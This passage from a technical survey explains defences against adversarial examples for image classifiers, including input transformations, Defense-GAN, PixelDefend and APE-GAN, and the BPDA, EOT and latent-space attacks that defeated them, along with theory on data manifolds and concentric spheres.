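- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions. This disturbs the position and scale of the attacker's pattern.
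- Bit-depth reduction, here to 3 bits, removes small variations in pixel values.
- JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, also discards small variations.
- Total variance minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image as smoothly as it can from the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs. For each patch of the input, it picks at random from the ten most similar in a database of a million.

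Total variance minimisation looks for the image z that solves

minimise ‖ m ⊙ (z − x) ‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where the mask m is 1 for pixels it keeps and 0 for those it drops, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so it penalises fine detail, including much of the attacker's change. Quilting goes further, since its output contains no pixel that the attacker has touched. But the attacker still influences which patches it selects.

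Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier on transformed images, which helped a great deal. They then attacked the retrained networks without accounting for the transformations, an oblivious attack that they called "gray-box". Accuracy under this attack was 41% to 50% with cropping, 31% to 48% with total variance minimisation, and 31% to 40% with quilting. Clean accuracy was 65% to 70%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction protected poorly even against this attack.

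At a smaller budget, the best of these defences kept over 60% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result before breaking the defences. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and combined the two against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every attack produced the label the attacker had chosen. Guo and colleagues suggested that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

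### Random resizing and thermometer encoding

Xie and colleagues proposed a simpler random defence, which came second in the 2017 competition that the HGD denoiser won. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack in their tests left 32.8% accuracy because it overfitted to a fixed set of these combinations. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the system ten times out of ten.

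Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Buckman and colleagues meant this to break the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Buckman and colleagues also devised an attack for the encoded inputs, and used it both to test the defence and to train a more robust version.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | After BPDA or EOT |
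|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The attacks in the last three rows had an L∞ budget of 0.031. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training only on examples from a comparatively weak attack, which did not teach the network to resist stronger ones. The original results already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

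### Does more randomness help?

If EOT works by averaging over a defence's random choices, a designer might add many more of them. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, did this with BaRT, which uses many individually weak transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise and zooming. BaRT picks several at random, applies them in a random order and draws new random settings for each. Choosing k transformations from n gives n! / (n − k)! possible sequences, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Five from 25 would give about 6.4 million, before counting the settings. The hope was that no single change to an image would survive them all.

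Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of previous work, and tested perturbations as large as 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. NVIDIA gives the accuracy under attack as 57.1%, but this is top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with both BPDA and EOT, so it seemed to have passed the tests that earlier defences failed. In late 2022, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still described BaRT as one of the few defences to withstand attacks tailored to it.

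Sitawarin and colleagues had cast doubt on that a few months earlier. They could not get the original code or trained networks, so they rebuilt BaRT with help from its designers and tested it on Imagenette with perturbations of up to 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. An attack that used learned approximations of the transformations, like the original attack, reduced accuracy to 52.3%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2%.

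They then tried to build the best random defence they could. It drew on 33 transformations, all differentiable or replaced by differentiable versions, and an automated search tuned their strengths. They also improved the attack. Standard EOT averages the loss over random draws, but they averaged the logits first and then maximised

max{ Fⱼ : j ≠ y } − F(y),

where F is the average of the logits over the draws and y is the correct class. This made the gradients vary less from one draw to the next. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next ones and smooths out the noise.

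| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, standard EOT exposed almost none of the defence's weakness. Both the choice of loss and the momentum mattered. The new attack left 51% accuracy without momentum, and momentum alone left 23%. AutoAttack did worst because its component attacks usually stop after the classifier's first mistake, which may be due to chance when the defence is random.

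In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most random defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. In slides, Gao calls such defences "not promising" but concedes that randomness still makes black-box attacks harder.

### The trade-off between accuracy and protection

A mild transformation barely changes the image, so the classifier keeps its accuracy, but most of the attacker's perturbation also survives. BPDA can also approximate such a transformation well with the identity function. A harsh transformation destroys more of the perturbation, along with detail that the classifier needs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, switching from 5-bit colour to a median filter raised average accuracy under oblivious attack from 20.6% to 77.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. The median filter gave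 no benefit against He and colleagues' adaptive attack.

Retraining the classifier on transformed images recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it also teaches the classifier to give the same answer whichever transformation a random defence draws. The more consistent its answers become, the more likely it is that a change to an image that fools it under one draw will also fool it under the others. Gao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and invariance.

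The fairest way to judge whether a transformation is worth its drawbacks is to compare it with adversarial training at similar clean accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results make this comparison possible.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0% |
| Tuned random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% |
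| Adversarial training alone | 81.9% | 45.3% |

The random transformations lowered clean accuracy as much as adversarial training did and gave less protection. On Imagenette, however, they kept much higher clean accuracy (89.0% against 78.3%), but their robust accuracy was only 6.3%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training. Training the random defence on adversarial examples raised its robust accuracy there only to 8.7%. For this training, Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 attack steps per example, but their attack needed more than a thousand to reach full strength.

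It is still unclear whether newer filters help. In 2025, Räber and colleagues tested learned image compressors, which are modern relatives of JPEG, and most failed against adaptive attacks. DRIFT, also from 2025, did well against BPDA and EOT in its designers' tests, but standard EOT also made the tuned defence on Imagenette look about 70% accurate. An attack with the improved loss and momentum would be a more demanding test of DRIFT.

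## Does projecting an image onto a generative model's output remove the attack?

Blurring and JPEG compression discard detail without using any information about what a digit or a cat looks like. A generative model has learned to produce such images, so a defender can replace a suspicious image with the most similar one the model can produce. If the model never produces the attacker's pattern, the replacement should lack it. Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and APE-GAN, three defences from 2017 and 2018, use this approach with different models.

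### How Defense-GAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set. Training solves

minimise over G, maximise over D: average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z.

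The discriminator gets better at spotting generated images, and the generator gets better at producing images that pass as real. After training, the defender keeps only the generator and uses its range, the set of all images it can produce, in place of the data manifold.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on ordinary images, using a variant (the Wasserstein GAN) that is easier to train. To classify an image x, their defence follows four steps:

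1. Draw R random latent codes.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂², the squared distance between the generated image and x.
3. Keep the code z* whose image ends up closest to x.
4. Classify G(z*) instead of x.

In most tests L was 200 and R was 10, which means 2,000 gradient computations before the classifier receives anything.

Samangouei and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for an ideal GAN, the distance from a natural image to the nearest generated one shrinks towards zero during training. The defence should then leave natural images almost unchanged. The researchers had no such result for adversarial images, and only hypothesised that the projection would remove most of an attack.

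Projection should remove most of a random change to an image. Close to any one image, the range of a generator with 128 latent numbers is roughly a flat surface of at most 128 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so projecting a random change onto it keeps only about 16% of the change's squared length (128/784). But an attacker can look for a change that lies along the surface, which projection would not remove.

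### What Samangouei and colleagues reported

In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier, the generator and even the random starting codes. The table shows the range of accuracy across four MNIST classifiers.

| White-box attack on MNIST | No defence | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ 0.3 | 2.2–33.1% | 8.2–19.1% | 95.6–98.9% |
| Random step, then FGSM, L∞ 0.3 | 1.7–17.9% | 9.1–17.1% | 94.4–98.8% |
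| Carlini-Wagner, L2, no limit | 3.2–14.1% | 2.1–3.8% | 91.6–98.9% |

The black-box attacker trained a substitute classifier, starting with 150 real images and adding synthetic ones labelled by querying the target, then ran FGSM on the substitute. As the maximum perturbation grew from 0.1 to 0.3, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST, but from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues point out that a perturbation of 0.3 makes Fashion-MNIST images hard even for people to classify, so the defence is not responsible for all of that drop.

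The number of search steps also mattered. These results are for one MNIST classifier with ten random starts and a black-box budget of 0.3:

| Search steps L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A longer search for a matching generator output reproduces a clean image more faithfully, but it also reproduces more of an attacker's noise. Stopping early is therefore part of the defence, but the best stopping point depends on an attack the defender hasn't seen. The number of random starts mattered even more than the length of the search. With 100 steps and a single start, clean accuracy was only 70%, because the search often got stuck on a poor match.

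### Signs that the attacks were weak

Two of the three white-box attacks took a single gradient step. The third, the Carlini-Wagner attack, ran for only 100 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 against MagNet. Each attack needed a gradient through the 200-step search. Samangouei and colleagues counted the difficulty of computing this gradient as one of the defence's strengths.

The results suggest that this gradient was useless. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working attack should nearly always succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit, yet accuracy stayed above 91%. Athalye and colleagues took failures like this as a sign that computing gradients through the whole search had made them unusable.

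The black-box attack also lowered accuracy more than the white-box one. For one Fashion-MNIST classifier, Defense-GAN kept 87.9% accuracy against white-box FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3, but only 58.6% and 47.9% against FGSM examples made on two substitute models. A white-box attacker could have trained those substitutes too, so the true white-box accuracy can't be higher than the black-box figures.

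The comparisons with other defences are hard to interpret for similar reasons. MagNet's reformer is a short network with a usable gradient, and its designers never claimed that it would survive a white-box attack. Defense-GAN's long search hid the gradient, which probably explains much of its lead of nearly 80 percentage points. The adversarial training in the comparison used only FGSM examples, a method that Mądry and colleagues had already shown to fail against stronger attacks.

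### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a model called PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time in reading order. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

On CIFAR-10, adversarial images at a budget of 8/255 had systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, which seems to support the manifold hypothesis. Images with random noise of the same size also had low probabilities, but the classifier still got 87% of them right, so low probability alone doesn't explain why adversarial examples fool the classifier.

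PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. Finding it exactly is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based search usually made the image less probable. Song and colleagues instead replaced the image's values one at a time, each with the most probable value within 16/255 of the original, given the replacements already made.

They attacked the classifier alone with several methods, passed the results through PixelDefend, and reported accuracy under whichever attack did most damage:

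| CIFAR-10 system | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defence | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training (iterative attack) | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 80% | 61% | 48% |
| ResNet, FGSM training and PixelDefend | 86–88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |

ResNet and VGG are standard classifier designs. The attacks on PixelDefend were oblivious, meaning that they did not take the defence into account. The comparison therefore favours PixelDefend, because the attacks on the adversarially trained network did take into account that network's only defence, its training.

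Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by computing gradients through every step of the purification. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours the attack had produced 100 "adversarial" images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such examples are hard to find, and argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. They released their code and invited attacks.

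Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for purification. This suits PixelDefend because it changes no pixel value by more than 16/255, so its output stays close to its input. With perturbations of up to 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported for an ordinary ResNet. Athalye and colleagues did not attack exactly the same system, because they used a newer version of PixelCNN for which a trained model was available. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method made it no more robust.

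### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, avoided the slow search. Their generator takes the suspicious image itself as input, in place of a random code, and returns a cleaned version in one pass. It trains on pairs of FGSM examples and their originals, with the loss

ξ₁ · (mean squared pixel error) + ξ₂ · (penalty when the discriminator recognises the output as cleaned),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are weights. The first term is a denoiser's usual loss. The second pushes the output towards images that look natural.

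On MNIST, APE-GAN cut the error rate under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack from 100% to 1.5%, and on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 30.5%. It did worse against attacks that change only a few pixels, with errors of 27.0% and 38.6% on MNIST. The MNIST error rate under FGSM also rose from 2.8% at a budget of 0.3 to 21.0% at 0.4, a larger change than APE-GAN had been built to handle. Shen and colleagues called their attacks white-box because the attacker had full access to the classifier, but the attacker did not account for APE-GAN.

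APE-GAN is an ordinary differentiable network, so breaking it needed no new technique. Carlini and Wagner applied their usual attack to the generator and classifier together, and it produced the chosen wrong label every time. APE-GAN raised the average L2 change needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

They then found that the adversarial images lay at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and APE-GAN's "cleaned" versions at 5.8. These distances don't match the L2 changes just given, and the paper doesn't state their units, but the increase shows that the attack had made the generator add distortion. Faint lines in the adversarial image became more pronounced in the output, much as the HGD denoiser later amplified attacks in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

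### Why Defense-GAN lasted longer

Defense-GAN's search was inexact, and this error protected it by disrupting adversarial examples that would have beaten an exact search. BPDA reduced its accuracy on MNIST only to 55%.

The budget for this attack was also large. Athalye and colleagues gave it as 0.0051, the L2 length of the change divided by the number of pixels. Multiplying by 784 gives an L2 change of about 4.0, equivalent to flipping 16 pixels from black to white or changing every pixel by 0.14. Fooling their undefended classifier took an average L2 change of only 1.45, so Defense-GAN did make the attack much harder, even though its original figures were far too high.

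In slides for a conference talk, Carlini (2018) suggested Defense-GAN as a challenge for other researchers, since his group had broken it "only partially".

### The latent-space attack

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simplified defence called Invert-and-Classify. It searches for the generated image closest to the input, rejects the input if the distance is at or above a threshold η, and otherwise classifies the generated image. The generator can be taken from a GAN or can be the decoder of an autoencoder.

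Suppose an attacker changes a real image x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, and the system accepts both. The search replaces x with G(z) and x′ with G(z′), each less than η away from the image it replaces. By the triangle inequality, the two generated images can differ by at most η + ε + η. An attacker can therefore forget about real images and solve

maximise over z and z′: L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε.

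Jalal and colleagues' overpowered attack looks for two similar generated images that the classifier f labels as differently as possible. They call it overpowered because the attacker controls both images and where each search ends up. If even the best pair gets similar outputs, no attack within the budget can change the system's answer by much. But finding a pair with very different outputs doesn't prove that a real attack exists. On photographs of faces, the pairs they found did not change the full system's answers, because the real search failed to return the exact codes.

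To beat Defense-GAN, they had to start from a given test image x of class y and allow for the search's errors. They solved

maximise over z: average over τ of [ max{Zᵢ(u) : i ≠ y} − Z_y(u) ], where u = G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂,

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ ≤ 4.0.

Here Z(u) are the classifier's logits, τ is random noise, and σ sets its size. The attack image is G(z), which lies within the generator's range. The noise simulates errors the search might make, so the attack applies EOT to those errors and finds an image surrounded by others that the classifier also gets wrong. Each step averaged over 100 draws of noise.

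Jalal and colleagues' attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55% to 3% on the full MNIST test set, with the same budget and settings that Athalye and colleagues had used. Those settings included 20,000 search steps, far more than the 200 that Samangouei and colleagues recommended, and long searches are known to preserve an attacker's noise. Jalal and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with the original 200 steps and ten starts. The shorter search gave more variable results, so they tried several larger values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

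### Later versions of the idea

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), including two of Defense-GAN's designers, sped up its search in *Invert and Defend* by training a second network to guess the latent code, then refining the guess by gradient descent. Their results also suggest why Defense-GAN was tested only on simple images. A classifier correctly labelled only 44% of unattacked CIFAR-10 test images after they were rebuilt with the original kind of search and a fairly simple GAN. The new method raised this to 59%, still far below the 90% or more that ordinary classifiers reach.

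Lin and colleagues reported that their version withstood BPDA. That is weak evidence, since BPDA had also had limited success against Defense-GAN. As Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) explain in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, BPDA with the identity function does poorly because it assumes that the projected image is close to the attacker's image, and a generator with few latent variables can't closely reproduce most images.

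Their own attack estimates how the final code z* changes as the image changes. They let the search finish, take five steps back uphill from z*, and then descend again. The gradient passes through only those last few steps, so it doesn't vanish. They tested the attack on a task with two digits, 3 and 5. With 32 latent numbers, the attack needed an average L2 change of 2.8 (converted to the 0 to 1 scale), compared with 3.6 for BPDA. With 8, the figures were 2.9 and 5.8. The cruder 8-number generator made Defense-GAN look much more robust under BPDA but hardly more robust under the better attack.

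Chen and colleagues nevertheless judged Defense-GAN's protection comparable to that of adversarial training. This is compatible with the 3% accuracy that Jalal and colleagues measured. If an average change of about 2.8 is enough to cause misclassification, an attack with a budget of 4.0 should succeed on most images, while a smaller budget would leave many correctly classified. The 3% figure shows that the original white-box claims were wrong, but it doesn't give Defense-GAN's accuracy at the smaller budgets often used for L2 attacks on MNIST.

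Researchers have kept looking for better generators. Most recent work uses diffusion models, but *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) purifies images with an encoder and a generator trained in advance. *OTAD* (2024) notes that a good generative model may be hard to train when data are scarce.

### The Robust Manifold Defense

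Jalal and colleagues also used their attack to train a better classifier. On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on test images levelled off at about 90%. Pairs of generated images provide new examples not tied to any training image. They are also easier to search for, since a latent code is much shorter than an image.

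The Robust Manifold Defense adds these pairs to the training objective:

minimise over θ: μ · [ max over z, z′ of L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) ] + (1 − μ) · [ average of L( y, f(x) ) over training images ],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, μ sets the balance between the two terms, and the images in each pair may differ by at most 2η + 2ε. In practice, Jalal and colleagues started from a network trained against PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5. They found 50 pairs that it labelled differently, took one small training step to bring its answers closer together, and returned to ordinary adversarial training for five epochs. They repeated this cycle about ten times. More frequent use of the pairs could make the classifier learn the generator's flaws and end up guessing at random.

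The generator is needed only for training. The trained MNIST classifier labels incoming images directly, so it is no longer an input-transformation defence. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

| PGD attack on MNIST | Adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
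| L2 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| L2 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| L2 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| L2 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

At an attack budget of 1.5, the Robust Manifold Defense beats TRADES by 4.4 percentage points. All three networks were trained for that budget. When it was raised to 2.5, the other two lost between 14 and 23 points, while the Robust Manifold Defense lost only one. This may be extra robustness, as Jalal and colleagues present it, but Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget barely helping the attacker as a sign of obfuscated gradients.

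The comparison also used only PGD, which can overestimate robustness on this kind of task. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several L2 attacks on three other MNIST models. PGD was the second-best attack there, but robust accuracy under PGD was on average 10 points higher than under the strongest attack, and 50 points higher in the worst case. An error of even five points would erase the lead over TRADES, unless PGD also overestimated the robustness of TRADES.

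Jalal and colleagues released the trained classifier, so anyone can test it with stronger attacks. No later published attack appears to have lowered the 96.26% figure, which remains an upper bound measured only with PGD.

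## Would a perfect projection onto natural images be enough?

The attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN beat particular generative models and search methods, so a designer might hope that better ones would succeed. In the ideal case, the defender would have a perfect projection, which always returns the natural image nearest to its input. The case for such a defence has four premises:

- Natural images lie on a manifold, with a separate piece for each class.
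- Adversarial examples lie off the manifold.
- The projection returns the nearest natural image, which belongs to the right class.
- The classifier is right on natural images.

According to *NAPPure* (2025), purification methods typically rely on the idea that attacked images leave the manifold of natural images. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) give a formal version of the argument in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume that the parts of the manifold belonging to different classes never touch. If a classifier is right everywhere on the manifold, any image it gets wrong, including any adversarial example, must lie off it. This argument requires the classifier to be right on every natural image, not just on 99% of them.

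The projection then works if the attack is small compared with the gap between classes. Let x be a natural image, x′ the attacked version, at most ε away, and x* the natural image nearest to x′. Because x is itself a natural image within ε of x′, x* must be at least as close, so

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ‖x* − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2ε.

If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, x* belongs to the same class as x, and the classifier labels it correctly.

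A perfect projection would remedy one kind of failure. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) show that a classifier can be right on the whole manifold and wrong just beside it, because a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it. Jang and colleagues deliberately overfitted classifiers to points on two-dimensional curves, so that the decision boundaries ran very close to the data. Projecting inputs onto the exact curves largely repaired the boundaries.

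### Do attacks leave the manifold?

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a dataset whose manifold they knew. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked ordinary classifiers using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then looked for the letter image nearest to each adversarial example.

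The search almost always returned the original image. The attacker's changes were therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold, which is what a purifier needs to remove them. The results were similar on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

However, the search on FONTS kept the letter and typeface fixed at their true values, which a defender would not know. The search therefore could not show whether an image of a different letter was closer. The attack was also oblivious, so it was not designed to stay on the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the experiments in the papers reporting off-manifold examples used synthetic data and small datasets.

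### Errors that a projection leaves unchanged

An attacker using reparameterisation searches only among images that the projection would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues ran this attack on MNIST for 50,000 steps per image, with a generator like Defense-GAN's.

The attacks succeeded every time, so with a perfect projection onto the generator's range, the system's accuracy would be 0%. The average L2 change was about 2.1, 1.46 times the change needed to fool the undefended classifier. Some of that distance comes from the generator's failure to reproduce the original image exactly.

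But a generator can also produce shapes that nobody would write, so its range is not quite the manifold of natural images. FONTS avoids this problem, because every image on its manifold is a genuine letter by construction. Stutz and colleagues defined an on-manifold adversarial example of an image with label y as an altered image x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

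where p is the true probability of each label. The second condition is needed because a long enough path along the manifold can turn a 5 into a real 6, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

To find such examples, they changed an image's latent values z instead of its pixels:

maximise over ζ: L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

where dec is the decoder. On FONTS, the latent values set the letter's position, size, slant and rotation. For EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. The attack made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones, but they existed in every dataset tested.

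Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning plausible new images that the classifier gets wrong. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, though the link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary PGD attacks hardly changed.

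More training data therefore reduced only the errors on the manifold, whereas a projection would reduce only those off it. Using both seems promising, provided that a low test error leaves few errors that an attacker can reach.

### How rare errors can still be close to most images

A low test error does not guarantee that a perfect projection would be enough. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in n-dimensional space. The inner sphere, of radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, is the other. A perfect projection here rescales a point to length 1 or 1.3, whichever is nearer.

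With n = 500, they trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its sphere. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. A perfect projection onto the spheres would leave these errors unchanged, because they already lie on the spheres.

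Gilmer and colleagues proved that this problem affects any classifier that makes some errors on the inner sphere. If its accuracy there is p, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The proof uses a known result that, among error regions of a given size on a sphere, a cap around one pole has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n in size, so nearly all the sphere's area lies near the equator. A cap covering 1% of the sphere therefore extends down to a height of only 2.33/√n above the equator, and most points are about that far from it.

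For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a maximum average distance of 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million raises it only to 0.23.

The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a perfect projection returns a point to the correct sphere after any change smaller than 0.15. But if the classifier is 99% accurate, a point is on average at most 0.10 from a misclassified point on its own sphere. An attacker can therefore defeat a perfect projection even though the classes are well separated.

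The theorem does not rule out a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is right everywhere if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. In a random point, the contributions of the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can concentrate the point's length in the coordinates where they are worst.

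### Do natural images behave like the spheres?

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, but Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST is different. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which digits vary most, with 1% of digits beyond it, and treated that side as a hypothetical error region. Digits were on average 6.59 away from this region, but only 1.3 away from the errors of a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

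Natural images may also vary in far fewer directions than a 500-dimensional sphere. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites estimates of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100 and 45 for ImageNet. When Gilmer and colleagues trained their first network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show that a robust classifier exists when each class is concentrated in a small region and the classes are well separated. Suppose at most a share δ of each class lies outside its region, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's region. They prove that some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under L2 attacks of size ε. They also prove a partial converse, that if a robust classifier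 exists, at least one class must be concentrated in a small volume. People recognise images despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably have this structure. Their proof does not give a general method for finding the robust classifier.

For the two spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) does give a method for building a robust classifier. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. If a program links every pair of data points whose distance is at most slightly above 1.41, it connects the points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. A classifier can use this difference to be robust, although standard networks have great difficulty learning a robust classifier.

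### When the nearest image belongs to the wrong class

A projection can also return an image from the wrong class. Suppose images have only two pixel values, u and v, class A is the line v = 0, and class B is the curve v = 0.4 + u². The classes are closest at u = 0, where the gap is 0.4. An attacker starts with the class A image (0, 0) and raises v by 0.25. The new point is 0.25 from class A but 0.15 from class B, so a perfect projection returns (0, 0.4), and a perfect classifier labels it B. At (1, 0), where the curves are further apart, no change of 0.25 would have this effect.

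Any other defence would face the same difficulty at that point. An attacker could also reach it from (0, 0.4) by lowering v by 0.15, and no classifier can give the right answer in both cases. Projection is reliable only if the budget is less than half the gap between classes, which is 0.2 in this example.

The gap also depends on how the defender measures distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best decision boundary for two concentric spheres differs between L2 and L∞. In 500 dimensions, a point with one coordinate equal to 1.1 and the rest zero has an L2 distance of 0.1 from the inner sphere of radius 1 and 0.2 from the outer sphere of radius 1.3. Its L∞ distance is also 0.1 from the inner sphere, but only 0.03 from the outer one. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 can therefore reach this point from the outer sphere, and an L2 projection will move it to the inner one. Defense-GAN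 had this mismatch in some tests, where it projected by L2 distance while FGSM attacked within an L∞ budget.

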